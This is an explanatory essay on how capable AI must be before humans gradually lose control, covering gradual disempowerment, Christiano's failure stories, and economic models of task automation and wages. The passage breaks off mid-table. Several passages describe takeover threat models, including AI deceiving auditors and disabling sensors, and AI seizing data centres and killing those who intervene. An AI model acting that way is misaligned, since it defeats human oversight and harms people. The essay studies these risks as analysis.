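# How capable AI must be for humans to lose control gradually

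## What slow loss of control means, and three measures of AI capability

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, loss of control means that people can no longer direct AI systems, or the institutions that run on them, and would find it extremely hard or impossible to regain that power. Most writing on the subject is about a sudden takeover, in which AI systems seize control against human resistance. Newer work describes a gradual loss, in which firms, governments and individuals hand work and decisions to AI because it is cheaper or better. Each handover makes sense to whoever makes it, but after some years little of importance still depends on people.

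A slow-failure scenario is any account in which humans lose control over years, through deployment and delegation. Delegation here means giving an AI the power to decide or act without human approval, or with approval that is only a formality. The best-known kind of slow failure is gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces people in them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the concept in *Position*, and by October 2026 CBS News had covered it in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026). Researchers disagree about how capable AI would have to be for any of this to happen, partly because they use "capable" in several senses.

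### Taking power and being given it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts, distinguishes active from passive loss of control. For active loss of control, AI would need to conceal its behaviour from oversight, plan and act on its own in complex environments, and defeat people's attempts to regain control. The report's longer list includes deception, persuasion and self-copying, though experts disagree about exactly which combination of abilities is needed and at what level. Most of these abilities matter because people would be resisting, for example by monitoring the AI or trying to shut it down. Together they make up takeover capability, the abilities an AI needs to take control from humans who are trying to keep it.

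Passive loss of control has no such opponent, because the people who could stop it are the ones choosing to use the AI. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes how people hand important decisions to AI because of competitive pressure and strong trust in its decisions, until those decisions become too complex or opaque to oversee. The system only has to be good enough that people with the authority to refuse it adopt it and keep using it. Even a bookkeeping program that can't deceive anyone or plan beyond the end of the month can be that good. A system able to outwit every security team in the world might not be adopted if nobody trusted it with work such as payroll.

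*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, disruption alone can make people lose control, even if neither AI nor anyone else gains it. The paper concludes that AI far below superhuman level can have this effect, and that the potential for it already exists. That is true on this definition, but the definition covers both an individual who can no longer get something done and a civilisation that can no longer govern itself. The paper also stresses that losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. For example, a company that no longer understands its own expenses software can still decide what business it is in. Slow-failure scenarios are about the higher levels, and weak AI's effects on the lower levels do not show what would happen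 at the higher ones.

### Competitiveness, reliability and breadth

Whether an organisation uses AI, and for how much of its work, depends on three properties that people often lump together when they call AI "powerful". An AI system is competitive at a task if it costs less, for the quality and speed it delivers, than the person who would otherwise do it. Reliability is how rarely the system fails across repeated and unusual cases, rather than how well it does on average or at its best. Breadth is the share of the tasks in a job, firm or economy that AI can do.

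A program can be competitive without being reliable or broad. For example, a firm's accounts department might enter supplier invoices, match payments against the bank statement, run the payroll, chase late payers and prepare the year-end accounts. The firm could buy a program that only enters invoices. If a clerk costs £4 an invoice and gets one in a hundred wrong, the program costs 20p and gets four in a hundred wrong, and each mistake costs £20 to put right, then an invoice costs £4.20 on average with the clerk and £1 with the program. The program is cheaper even though it makes four times as many errors and does only one of the department's dozens of jobs.

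Now suppose the firm considers a product that offers reliability alone. It matches payments to the bank statement, has made no errors in years of use, and stops to prompt the user when an entry makes no sense, but its licence costs more than the part-time bookkeeper. A general AI agent would offer breadth alone if it could attempt everything the six people do, including the tax return, but made mistakes so often and so unpredictably that the firm also had to pay someone to redo the work to check it.

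The properties do affect one another. If one in ten of the invoice program's mistakes sent £5,000 to a fraudster, those losses would average £20 an invoice and wipe out the savings from using the program. An unreliable system can still be competitive if its failures cost little, but reliability matters most when they are expensive. Average scores are a poor guide to how much failures will cost a buyer.

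Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, take their account of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have had to define it with care. They ask whether a system behaves the same way on repeated runs, whether it holds up when conditions change, whether its stated confidence matches its success, and how bad its failures are. One of their measures shows what an average can hide. Run each task several times, take the success rate *p* for that task, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average over all the tasks. Imagine two invoice programs that both get half their work right. One always succeeds with domestic invoices and always fails with foreign ones, so *p* is either 1 or 0 and the program scores 1. The other has an even chance with any invoice, so *p* is one half throughout and it scores 0. A manager can use the consistent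 program tomorrow by sending foreign invoices to a person. The erratic one is nearly worthless, because every entry needs checking. (A program that always failed would also score 1, so consistency is only one ingredient of reliability.)

Rabanser and colleagues deliberately leave the severity of failures out of their overall score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look fine in an average.

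Driverless taxis have high reliability but very little breadth, since they can only drive. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) cites figures showing that Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. The company began by operating only in parts of suburban Phoenix, with new roads and predictable sun. Skorburg contrasts Waymo's system with agents built on language models, which were released with a wide range of abilities but much weaker reliability.

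Some tasks matter more than others, which complicates measuring breadth. Suppose AI can do nineteen of the twenty steps in closing a firm's annual accounts, but the last is a judgement that the auditors will accept only from a qualified accountant. The firm still needs the accountant. The last step is a bottleneck task, meaning one that AI cannot do and without which the rest of the work has little value. AI that can do 95% of the tasks in an economy might therefore displace far fewer than 95% of the workers, depending on what is in the other 5%.

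### The best human and the available human

Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), has abilities comparable to human intelligence. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of AI progress, defines it almost the same way.

Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to AI extinction risk, that AI with human-level generality would probably lead quickly to superintelligence. They point to Go, where AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Go favors their argument because it has fixed rules and a clear winner. But even if AI improved as quickly at all cognitive work, human-level generality and superintelligence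 would still be different requirements, and humans might begin to lose control gradually before AI reached either.

Go also shows that AI can surpass the best human at a task with little effect on employment. Go programs beat everyone alive but put hardly anyone out of work, because few people played for a living. Employers compare AI with the person they could get to do the work, at the wage they offer and at the time they need it done. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, named this comparison in his 2023 essay *The Best Available Human Standard*. Our firm would compare AI with its six ordinary accountants rather than with the best accountant in the world, and at eleven at night before a filing deadline, none of the six may be available.

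So "better value than the available human" is a separate threshold, and AI can cross either one without the other. A mediocre system can be better value than a worker if it is cheap enough, and a brilliant one can be worse value if it costs more to run than the worker's salary. The value threshold also depends on local wages and on who is there to hire, so a single date for when AI "overtakes humans" would hide most of the variation. If workers accept lower pay to keep their jobs, the threshold rises, and AI has to become cheaper or better to replace them.

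### Richer with less say, or unable to live

Disempowerment has two degrees, relative and absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, and may grow richer, but have less control over what happens. For example, a household might live comfortably on dividends from companies it cannot influence, while AI drafts the government's budget and nobody seriously amends it. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot secure basic needs such as food and shelter.

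Relative and absolute disempowerment may require different AI capabilities. AI that does only desk work might be enough for relative disempowerment, if that work includes deciding who gets credit, what gets built and which policies reach a minister. People could still work as bricklayers and eat well, but have very little say in decisions. Absolute disempowerment seems harder to reach with such AI, because there is a reason to keep people fed as long as the economy needs their manual labour. It might require AI that also does the physical work, leaving people with nothing to sell. Or it might require no further capability, only a political failure in which the owners of very productive machines stop sharing the proceeds. A claim that "humans lose control" at some level of AI is hard to assess unless it is clear which of the two outcomes is meant.

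### Starting, completing and making permanent

What starts a slow loss of control, what completes it and what makes it irreversible are separate questions, but people often present an answer to one as an answer to all three.

Gradual loss of control can begin with AI that is competitive at some tasks, even if its abilities are not broad. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how human deliberation begins to seem like a source of delay once AI systems are allocating resources at machine speed, so institutions rationally remove it. The scenario is set in about 2049, so this is conjecture, but the incentive is familiar from any office where an approval step holds up the work.

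Completing the loss of control requires more than starting it. A government can let AI screen benefit claims while its ministers keep the power to scrap the system next week. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how far the loss has gone using a notional scale of human agency from 0 to 1, where agency means people's practical ability, through institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. Nobody has calibrated the scale, and the paper proposes no universal threshold. Still, getting close to 0 seems to require either considerable breadth or delegation of the highest-level decisions, because if only people can do an essential task, they can refuse to do it.

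A value near 0 might still be temporary. The same paper counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost, for good, every realistic means of restoring their influence; dependence or a temporary loss of control is not enough. Uuk and colleagues describe a similar scheme by Stix and colleagues, who sort losses of control by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the consequences are to interrupt. A severe loss is "bounded" if people can still interrupt it and "strict" only if it is also persistent.

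A society might not regain skills it has lost. In the mathematical model in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), the speed at which a society relearns a skill depends on how much of the skill it has left. If speed is proportional to remaining skill, a society with a hundredth of its former skill starts relearning at a hundredth of the speed, and one with almost none barely recovers through policy alone. This result follows from how the model represents learning, and a country with textbooks, archives and foreign teachers would presumably relearn faster than in the model.

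Competition could also keep humans from regaining control, if any firm or state that took work back from AI would lose to rivals that did not. In that case, AI would only need to stay competitive. If AI systems instead had to stop humans from taking power back themselves, a slow loss of control would eventually require the same takeover capability that a sudden takeover requires from the start.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes smaller AI-driven disruptions that wear down institutions and markets until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. In that scenario, the loss of control becomes complete and irreversible at the same time. Gradual disempowerment needs no triggering event, so years might pass between people losing most of their influence and losing the ability to recover it.

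There are five positions on how capable AI must be for humans to lose control gradually. One is that AI only needs to be competitive across enough of the work, because organisations that keep people in charge fall behind those that don't. Another, which draws on economics, is that people keep their leverage until AI can do almost every task, because the remaining bottleneck tasks become more valuable as everything else gets cheaper. Those most worried about a sudden takeover reply that AI able to replace people on that scale could already seize power, so a gradual loss of control would never have time to finish. Others think capability is the wrong thing to measure, and that the outcome depends on who owns the AI and whether it is aligned, meaning that it tries to do what the people it serves want. Still others think the pace depends on adoption, because organisations take years to rebuild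 their work around technology they could already buy.

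## The case that competitive AI is enough

The view that AI only has to be competitive rests on what happens to organisations that refuse to use it. Imagine an industry of equally large firms in which one in ten hands its management to AI. Cheaper and quicker decisions let these firms grow by 10% a year while the others grow by 5%. If nothing else changes, they will produce just over half of the industry's output after fifty years. With a smaller advantage, they would take longer to reach the same share, provided that the advantage lasted. The AI only has to remain better value than the managers it replaced, which doesn't require it to be brilliant or trick anyone. In practice the change would probably be faster because the other firms would copy the successful ones, although a law could stop it.

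### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set out the fullest version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They start from the view that today's economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, though far from perfectly. They call this "alignment", a word usually applied to AI systems. People keep institutions aligned partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because a factory can't run without workers and a government can't collect taxes if nobody cooperates. This unintended influence may matter more than the deliberate kind, but it is hard to notice because no society has ever been without it.

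If AI does the same work for less, institutions need people less, and people have less influence over them. A strike achieves little when the employer can run the plant without the strikers. An industry that people refuse to work in on moral grounds can use AI instead. Managers who object and keep people in charge lose business to managers who don't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Kulveit and colleagues stress that every AI system could be doing what its operator asked while the economy or the state as a whole serves people's needs less and less.

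Governments regulate companies and voters replace governments, but the same connections that let institutions check each other can also spread the damage. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, for example, that replaces the lost wages, but citizens then depend on the government's payments while the government no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues also point to the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. Governments eventually restricted smoking, so the example shows only that checks can be slow. Whether slow checks are good enough depends on how fast AI takes over the work.

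### What AI must do in the economy, culture and the state

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and pay for work has stayed near 60% of national income for over a century. Companies have a reason to make what people want because people spend their earnings on it. If AI does the work instead, people lose those earnings and companies lose that reason, unless people get money some other way.

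To have this effect across a whole economy, AI must take over more than a few occupations. Earlier machines took over weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work that the machines couldn't do. People using calculators, for example, still had to know which sums to do. Following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could be different, because it might compete with or outperform people across "nearly all cognitive domains", including knowing which sums to do. They also expect AI to make better and faster decisions than people about investments and supply chains. In one of their figures, wages rise for a while and then collapse before AI can do every task.

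AI could become competitive at a job before it does the work better than people. A firm can copy a trained system for the price of the computing, whereas each new accountant takes years to train. Employers owe payroll taxes and a minimum wage for people but not for software. They may also stop training people for a job as soon as they expect AI to do it, which would leave fewer people able to do it and make the switch more likely.

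*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes something similar in software development. AI's output is still uneven and depends heavily on human judgement, checking and maintenance, but a decline in junior jobs already threatens the supply of future experts. This is good evidence that mediocre AI can cause a society to lose skills, but weaker evidence that it can cause people to lose control, because a firm that needs experienced engineers to check the AI's work still depends on people who can refuse or resign.

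Culture has the lowest threshold of the three. AI doesn't yet always match the best human stories, songs and pictures, but people already use it widely because it is cheap and can tailor its output to them. Many also turn to AI for company or advice, even where the conversation is worse than a friend's, because it is always patient and available. Mistakes also do less harm in culture, since a listener can skip a dull song after a few seconds, while a payroll error can leave someone unable to pay the rent.

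Kulveit and colleagues base their worry about culture on an evolutionary view of it, in which ideas and customs compete to spread. Until now, ideas and customs have needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can create, choose and pass on ideas themselves, a harmful idea could keep spreading however much it hurt people. An early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Some models from other companies would then adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting.

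Nobody designed Sydney to spread, and the model behind it was weak by today's standards. But it did little harm, and companies now usually adjust their models to suppress it. So ideas can spread through weak AI without people losing control of culture. Kulveit and colleagues give an example of partial loss, the Indigenous cultures of North America, which in some ways are more expressive than ever but have little influence in the states around them. A culture that no longer needed people at all would require much more capable AI, able to replace human thought in every role it plays in making, judging and passing on ideas.

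States need people for taxes, force and law. AI that produces most of the economy's output will also generate most of the revenue, so states will depend less on people for taxes. Some oil-rich states are already funded by oil rather than taxes, and their governments tend to be less answerable to their citizens.

Replacing soldiers and police with AI is harder. Even a dictator needs them, and they may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. To remove that limit, AI would have to watch the population, predict unrest and run armed units that can stop it. This route to human disempowerment also works best if the AI stays under its owner's control, because part of its appeal to a ruler is that, unlike a human official, it doesn't build its own power base.

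In law, AI already drafts contracts and analyses documents. For humans to lose control gradually, it would also have to write and interpret legislation, and perhaps decide cases. Politicians could keep their formal powers while relying on AI to work out which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws mean.

### When the numbers look good

Kulveit and colleagues think institutions could drift even if each AI system does as its operators ask. Paul Christiano, an American AI alignment researcher, had earlier described the separate problem that people can only train AI towards goals they can measure. Part I of his 2019 essay "What failure looks like" describes the slow-failure scenario, and part II covers AI systems that seek influence for themselves.

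A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages, count which ones work and improve by trial and error. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would make his life better has no such results to count by polling day. Organisations already find measurable goals easier to pursue than unmeasurable ones, and machine learning widens the gap by searching through far more strategies than people could try. For example, a police force might end up with AI that is excellent at lowering the number of reported crimes but does little to prevent crime.

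For a while, people notice such failures and fix them by measuring something better. As the systems grow more complex, people need AI to design the fixes too, and they can judge that AI only by its measured results. Income rises and official figures look good. Informed people disagree about whether anything is wrong, and any country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that humans have lost control. In a survey of AI safety and governance researchers conducted around 2021, respondents on average gave part I 18% of the total probability of existential catastrophes caused by AI, slightly more than they gave a takeover by a single superintelligence.

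*Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) focuses mainly on why people wouldn't reverse course. Most of the reasons it gives require only that AI be useful. Firms and states that refuse it are at a disadvantage, the people who profit from it lobby against limits, the evidence of harm is ambiguous, and people lose the skills they would need to replace it. Clarke finds the same pattern in the spread of farming, even though crops have no intelligence. On one reading of the archaeological evidence, early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but there were more of them, so they displaced their neighbours. After some generations they couldn't go back, because foraging would no longer have fed them all.

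Another of Clarke's examples, the British colonisation of New Zealand, fits the position less well. Each Māori tribe had good reason to trade land for guns, since tribes without guns suffered terribly in wars with those that had them. By 1848, the British had bought over 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. But they completed the colonisation through confiscation and war. The example is better evidence that a loss of control can begin gradually, through trade that benefits both sides, than that it can end without force.

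Another objection to part I is that people who depend on AI may still be able to correct its goals. YouTube's recommendation system began by maximising clicks, and the company later changed it to learn from viewers' feedback as well, without anyone having to give up YouTube. Part I ends in permanent loss of control only if people also become unable to see what is wrong or unable to correct it.

Christiano's second story, written in 2021, describes how this could happen. AI runs factories, invests money, designs weapons and builds more AI. Early failures are obvious. A financial adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report sales that never happened. People respond sensibly, with more cameras, more audits and penalties for anything that later turns out to be fraud.

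These measures work, but each makes the world harder to understand. At first people still understand enough to shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. Later they can tell whether a factory makes household goods or weapons only by asking another AI, and by then they can no longer control events. Although people gave the AI systems nearly all their power, the systems finally seize control by disabling or deceiving the sensors, taking the data centres, and stopping or killing anyone who tries to intervene.

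### Pressure in place of power

Martin and Clarke compared seven stories of AI takeover in 2021, including Christiano's and the Production Web, in which automated companies escape human control together. In the fast stories, a very capable system takes over before anyone can respond. In the slow stories, people have years to respond but keep deploying AI anyway, which needs explaining, and the usual explanation is intense competition. AI in the slow stories needs less capability to take over, because people have already given it money, factories and authority. For Christiano's part I, Martin and Clarke call the capability needed "effectively nil". Christiano's 2021 story requires some, including the ability to break into computer systems and perhaps to control drones, but less than a system starting with nothing would need.

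So the slow stories also make strong assumptions, though less about AI and more about people. If firms and governments make careful decisions and competition is mild, AI has to be more capable before things go badly wrong. Martin and Clarke offer one precedent for restraint and one against it. The United States and the Soviet Union did not use nuclear weapons in every war where they might have gained a temporary advantage. But countries did not give up fossil fuels when evidence of climate change appeared in the 1960s. Fuel was useful immediately, while the damage came later and fell on everyone. AI would be more like fossil fuels if it brought large profits and few visible accidents, and more like nuclear weapons if it caused frequent disasters.

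Scenarios in which humans lose control gradually also depend on AI becoming difficult to correct, even if the AI is never capable of a takeover. In the worst case, quick fixes work well enough at first for people to hand over more power, then fail once the systems are more capable. People would stay in control if quick fixes always worked, and a run of early accidents might persuade governments to stop if fixes never worked.

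### Many systems, none of them dangerous alone

Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk may require the least capability from any single AI system. In her illustration, set in 2040, AI has flooded public debate with false content, household devices are easy to hack, and surveillance has worn away trust in government. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments busy with their own crises can't coordinate a response. The danger comes from how these failures combine, since no single AI application poses an immediate existential threat.

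Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how far a shock can spread, but it is weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since supply chains and economies recovered.

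Even this scenario assumes more capable AI than its premise suggests. By 2040, AI systems maintain and improve themselves, which is partly why new jobs never appear in large numbers. Networks of hacked devices attack infrastructure with some autonomy, and laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. The result also differs from gradual disempowerment. People lose control because their institutions have collapsed, whereas in part I and in Kulveit and colleagues' account, the institutions may work very well.

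### How much the scenarios assume

The table compares the AI near the end of each scenario. Agency here means planning and acting towards a goal without step-by-step instructions.

| Scenario | Cognitive level | Breadth | Agency | Physical machinery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Matches or beats people in nearly all cognitive domains | Almost every role in the economy, culture and the state | Makes major decisions; doesn't need to seek power | Little for culture; automated police and armed forces for the state |
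| Christiano, part I | Human reasoning can't compete | A very large share of the economy, plus law enforcement and government | High, in pursuit of measurable goals | Runs factories and logistics; no violent takeover |
| Christiano's 2021 story | Designs and plans beyond human understanding | Industry, finance, regulation and defence | High; finally acts against people | Robots, automated factories and drones |
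| Kasirzadeh | Varies; no single system has to be extraordinary | Wide across all systems together, often narrow in each | Mixed, from simple tools to autonomous agents | Connected devices and infrastructure |

Only the last row comes close to describing AI of modest ability, and even there the systems together do a great deal. Kulveit and colleagues write about "incremental" progress, but the progress they describe ends with AI that is more competitive than people in almost all the functions of society. Many researchers would call that human-level AI or something beyond it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) makes the same assumption. It models gradual disempowerment as a chain of causes that starts with "AIs with general capabilities", which displace human labour and so lead people to lose their autonomy.

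Christiano's part I also involves capable AI, though it is easy to misread as a story about simple programs optimising for bad targets. One researcher summarised it as a catastrophe caused by narrow AI without agency, then withdrew the summary after a discussion that included Christiano. Martin and Clarke describe the AI in all seven of their stories, explicitly including part I, as highly agentic and generally capable. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes AI systems that have seen far more data about their field than any person, think very quickly and exist in great numbers. He adds that applying AI to a field currently forces people to learn how the field works, but that they may automate both tasks.

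The timing in part I is less gradual than it sounds, too. Christiano has said that he expects potentially catastrophic AI to arrive only shortly before an explosive acceleration in technology, so that to an onlooker the period he describes could be quite brief. For the 2021 story, he guessed that the world would take between three and thirty years to go from somewhat strange to unrecognisable, and he wrote with three years in mind. (Whether his stories also involve robot armies is a separate dispute.)

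The claim that AI doesn't need to be able to seize power still holds. People can hand over most of their influence to AI that couldn't have taken it from them, and only the 2021 story requires AI to use force at the end. The claim that AI only has to be competitive is harder to assess, because it combines a low standard for quality with a very high one for breadth. An AI that did every job in a firm slightly worse than the staff, at a tenth of the cost, might well replace them all, but if it did only half the jobs, even superbly, the firm would still depend on whoever did the rest.

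Some jobs also demand higher quality than others. A low price can make up for mediocre songs, and perhaps for mediocre bookkeeping, but not for losing a war under a mediocre general. Where mistakes can do that much harm, AI may have to be extremely good before anyone hands over the work, and those are often the jobs that give people the most power over everything else.

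## The case that almost every task must be automated first

A firm whose AI does nineteen of every twenty jobs still depends on the people who do the rest. According to one economic theory, this dependence lets people as a group keep much of their income, and the power to withhold essential work, until AI can do almost everything.

### The price of the last task

The argument depends on whether tasks are substitutes or complements. Tea and coffee are substitutes because someone can drink one instead of the other, so people buy less tea when coffee gets cheaper. Engines and wheels are complements because a car needs both, so a carmaker still has to buy engines however cheap wheels become.

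The elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, measures how much buyers switch between two things when their relative price changes. If one becomes 1% cheaper relative to the other, buyers use about σ% more of it relative to the other. When σ is 0, they always use the two in the same proportion. When σ is 1, the extra quantity makes up for the lower price, so each keeps its share of total spending. The cheaper thing's share grows when σ is above 1 and shrinks when σ is below 1, in which case a growing share goes to the one that stayed expensive.

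Suppose making a product takes ten tasks in fixed proportion, so that σ is 0. Machines do nine and a person does the tenth. Each task costs $1, so the product costs $10 and the human share of the cost is 10%. AI then cuts the cost of each of the nine tasks to one cent. The product now costs $1.09, of which $1 still goes to the person, so the human share has risen to about 92%. Some years later, AI becomes able to do the tenth task for one cent as well. The product's cost falls to ten cents, and the human share falls to zero in one step.

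The person might earn even more just before her task is automated. If customers would still pay $10 for the product and nobody else can do the tenth task, she can charge up to $9.91 for doing it. But the more she charges, the more a rival would gain by automating her task.

Labour's share can also stay high when people lose a lot of work. If people had done all ten tasks at the start, their share would have fallen only from 100% to 92%, while their pay for each product fell from $10 to $1. The firm would have to sell ten times as many products to keep the wage bill the same. If customers kept spending the same total, they would buy about nine times as many, which is nearly enough, but most people don't want that many more of some products, such as washing machines.

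Workers may lose their income late and abruptly, after a period in which those who still have jobs do very well. A whole economy is less likely to see a single sudden drop, because it makes thousands of products and AI will automate the last task in each at a different time. Each trade might lose its income suddenly while the national figures changed slowly.

### When one weak link spoils the product

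In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after a rubber O-ring seal failed in the cold. The crew would have died even if every other part had been perfect. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on this idea, in which the quality of a product depends on the quality of each task multiplied together. If each of ten tasks goes right 99% of the time, the product works about 90% of the time. If one task goes right only half the time, at least half the products fail, however well the other nine are done.

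Because the steps' success rates multiply, a careful worker becomes more valuable when the other steps improve. Suppose the other nine steps each go right 90% of the time. All nine go right only 39% of the time, so the product usually fails even when she does her part well. If AI then does those nine steps perfectly, her good work leads to a successful product about 2.6 times as often.

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) also model how a worker divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, she spends the freed hours on the others and does them better, which raises the value of the whole product. Her income can therefore rise while machines take over part of her job. Researchers often rate a job's exposure to AI by adding up the tasks that AI could do, and Gans and Goldfarb conclude that such ratings overstate how many people will lose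 work. The economics blog Marginal Revolution cited the paper as further reason to think that labour's share of income won't collapse.

The result holds for partial automation, but the same multiplication can later hurt the worker. Once machines do the other nine steps perfectly, every failed product is due to a mistake in her step. A firm that finds something more reliable than her then gains more from replacing her than it would have when the other steps also failed sometimes.

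AI may also take over tasks that people still do better. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) model production as a sequence of steps and allow a firm to give AI an unbroken run of them. The cheapest arrangement sometimes gives AI a step that people do better, because AI also does the steps before and after it. For example, if AI drafts a contract and later files it, a lawyer who does only the step between must read the draft, mark it up and hand it back. The firm may accept a slightly worse middle step to avoid the two extra handovers. Demirer and colleagues also find that, in existing automation, AI is more likely to carry out a step when it carries out the neighbouring ones, which fits the model.

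A task that people do best is a bottleneck only if a machine does it badly enough to justify interrupting the automated steps around it. This lowers the capability AI needs, but it also makes the change more abrupt, because a firm may automate nothing for years and then automate a whole run of steps at once. *Workflows and Automation* describes a similar jump with a different cause. Doing one task makes a worker better at related ones, so firms leave workers some tasks that a machine could do. Automating the first few tasks in such a cluster adds little to output, while automating the rest adds much more.

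### An economy with weak links everywhere

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI and economic growth in 2019. They found that bottlenecks might hold growth back even after machines had taken over most tasks, although growth could explode if AI automated everything, including research. Charles Jones has since made the model more realistic with Christopher Tonetti. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, combine the output of each task, *Y*ᵢ, into total output *Y* as follows:

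*Y* = (Σ *Y*ᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ below 1

If the output of every task but one becomes infinite, those tasks' terms in the sum go to zero, because their exponent is negative. Total output then equals the output of the remaining task.

The same formula gives the gain from making some tasks infinitely productive while everything else stays the same. If those tasks account for a share *s* of spending, output is multiplied by (1/(1−*s*))^(σ/(1−σ)). Software is about 2% of the American economy, so with σ at 0.5, free and unlimited software would raise output by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti also consider AI doing all cognitive work, a third of the economy, with infinite productivity. With σ at 0.3, their preferred value, output rises by a little under 20%. At 0.5 it rises by half, and at 0.75 it more than triples. The conclusion is therefore only as reliable as the estimate of σ, and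 firms that redesign their products to avoid an expensive task would in effect raise σ.

The historical evidence so far supports the economists. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, yet the share of income going to the owners of machines and other capital rose only from 35% to 42%. Machines took over more tasks, which raised capital's share, but they also became cheaper at the tasks they already did, which lowered it by nearly as much. The task figures are rough, since Jones and Tonetti got them by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines had taken them over. But only a very large error would reverse the pattern. Jones makes the same point about computers in an article summarised in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). A desktop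 computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but it has not made its owner more productive by the same factor.

The long-run division of income depends on a very small share of tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, if 3% of tasks can never be automated, capital owners' share of income eventually falls to zero and workers receive everything. If machines can do every task, the owners' share rises to 100%. In an intermediate case, where people's part of the work keeps shrinking but never disappears, it stays near 37%. Assuming AI continues past trends, growth looks the same in all three cases for the next 75 years, so nobody could tell from growth figures during that time which case they were in.

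The timing is much more open to dispute than the logic. In a second set of simulations, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists' modest forecasts and AI researchers' dramatic ones to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint. A researcher who expects AI to be able to do every task soon can accept the whole model and still expect explosive growth.

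Economics also gives reason to doubt that bottlenecks last. When one task accounts for 92% of a product's cost, inventors have a strong incentive to work on it. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve as they gather data, and finds that the economy approaches full automation even when tasks are complements, with more capital going to the tasks for which data is scarce. This result requires machines to keep improving without limit at every task as data accumulates, and nobody knows whether they will.

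In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) warns that weak links may slow the benefits of AI while bringing the risks sooner, because breaking just one can do great damage. An AI that is superhuman only at software could help someone hack the financial system long before AI made the economy much richer.

### Why pay can fall before the last task goes

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) assume that tasks are complements and find that wages can still collapse while there are tasks only people can do. They rank tasks by complexity, measured by how much computing a machine would need, and assume that automation advances from the simplest tasks upwards. At any point, machines can do every task up to a certain level of complexity, and only people can do the rest.

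Automation lowers wages when it crowds workers into the few tasks machines can't do. For example, an economy might have eleven equally important tasks, 100 machines and 10 workers, with each machine doing as much as a worker at any task it can do. When machines can do five of the tasks, each of those gets 20 machines, while the other six share 10 workers, fewer than two each. Workers are scarce, so they earn far more than a machine does. When machines can do ten of the tasks, each of those gets 10 machines, and all 10 workers move into the eleventh. One more worker would then add no more than one more machine, so employers pay a worker only what they would pay for a machine, even though no machine can do the worker's job.

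In general, workers stop being scarce once the ratio of automated to human tasks reaches the ratio of machines to workers. This threshold is the same for any σ, that is, however strongly the tasks depend on each other. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise until machines do about 80% of the tasks. From about 83% of the tasks, wages fall by about 85%, and by 91% a worker earns no more than a machine.

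Building more machines raises the threshold, so wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to investment. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios, each starting with about 61% of tasks automated and 66% of income going to workers.

| Scenario | How automation proceeds | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
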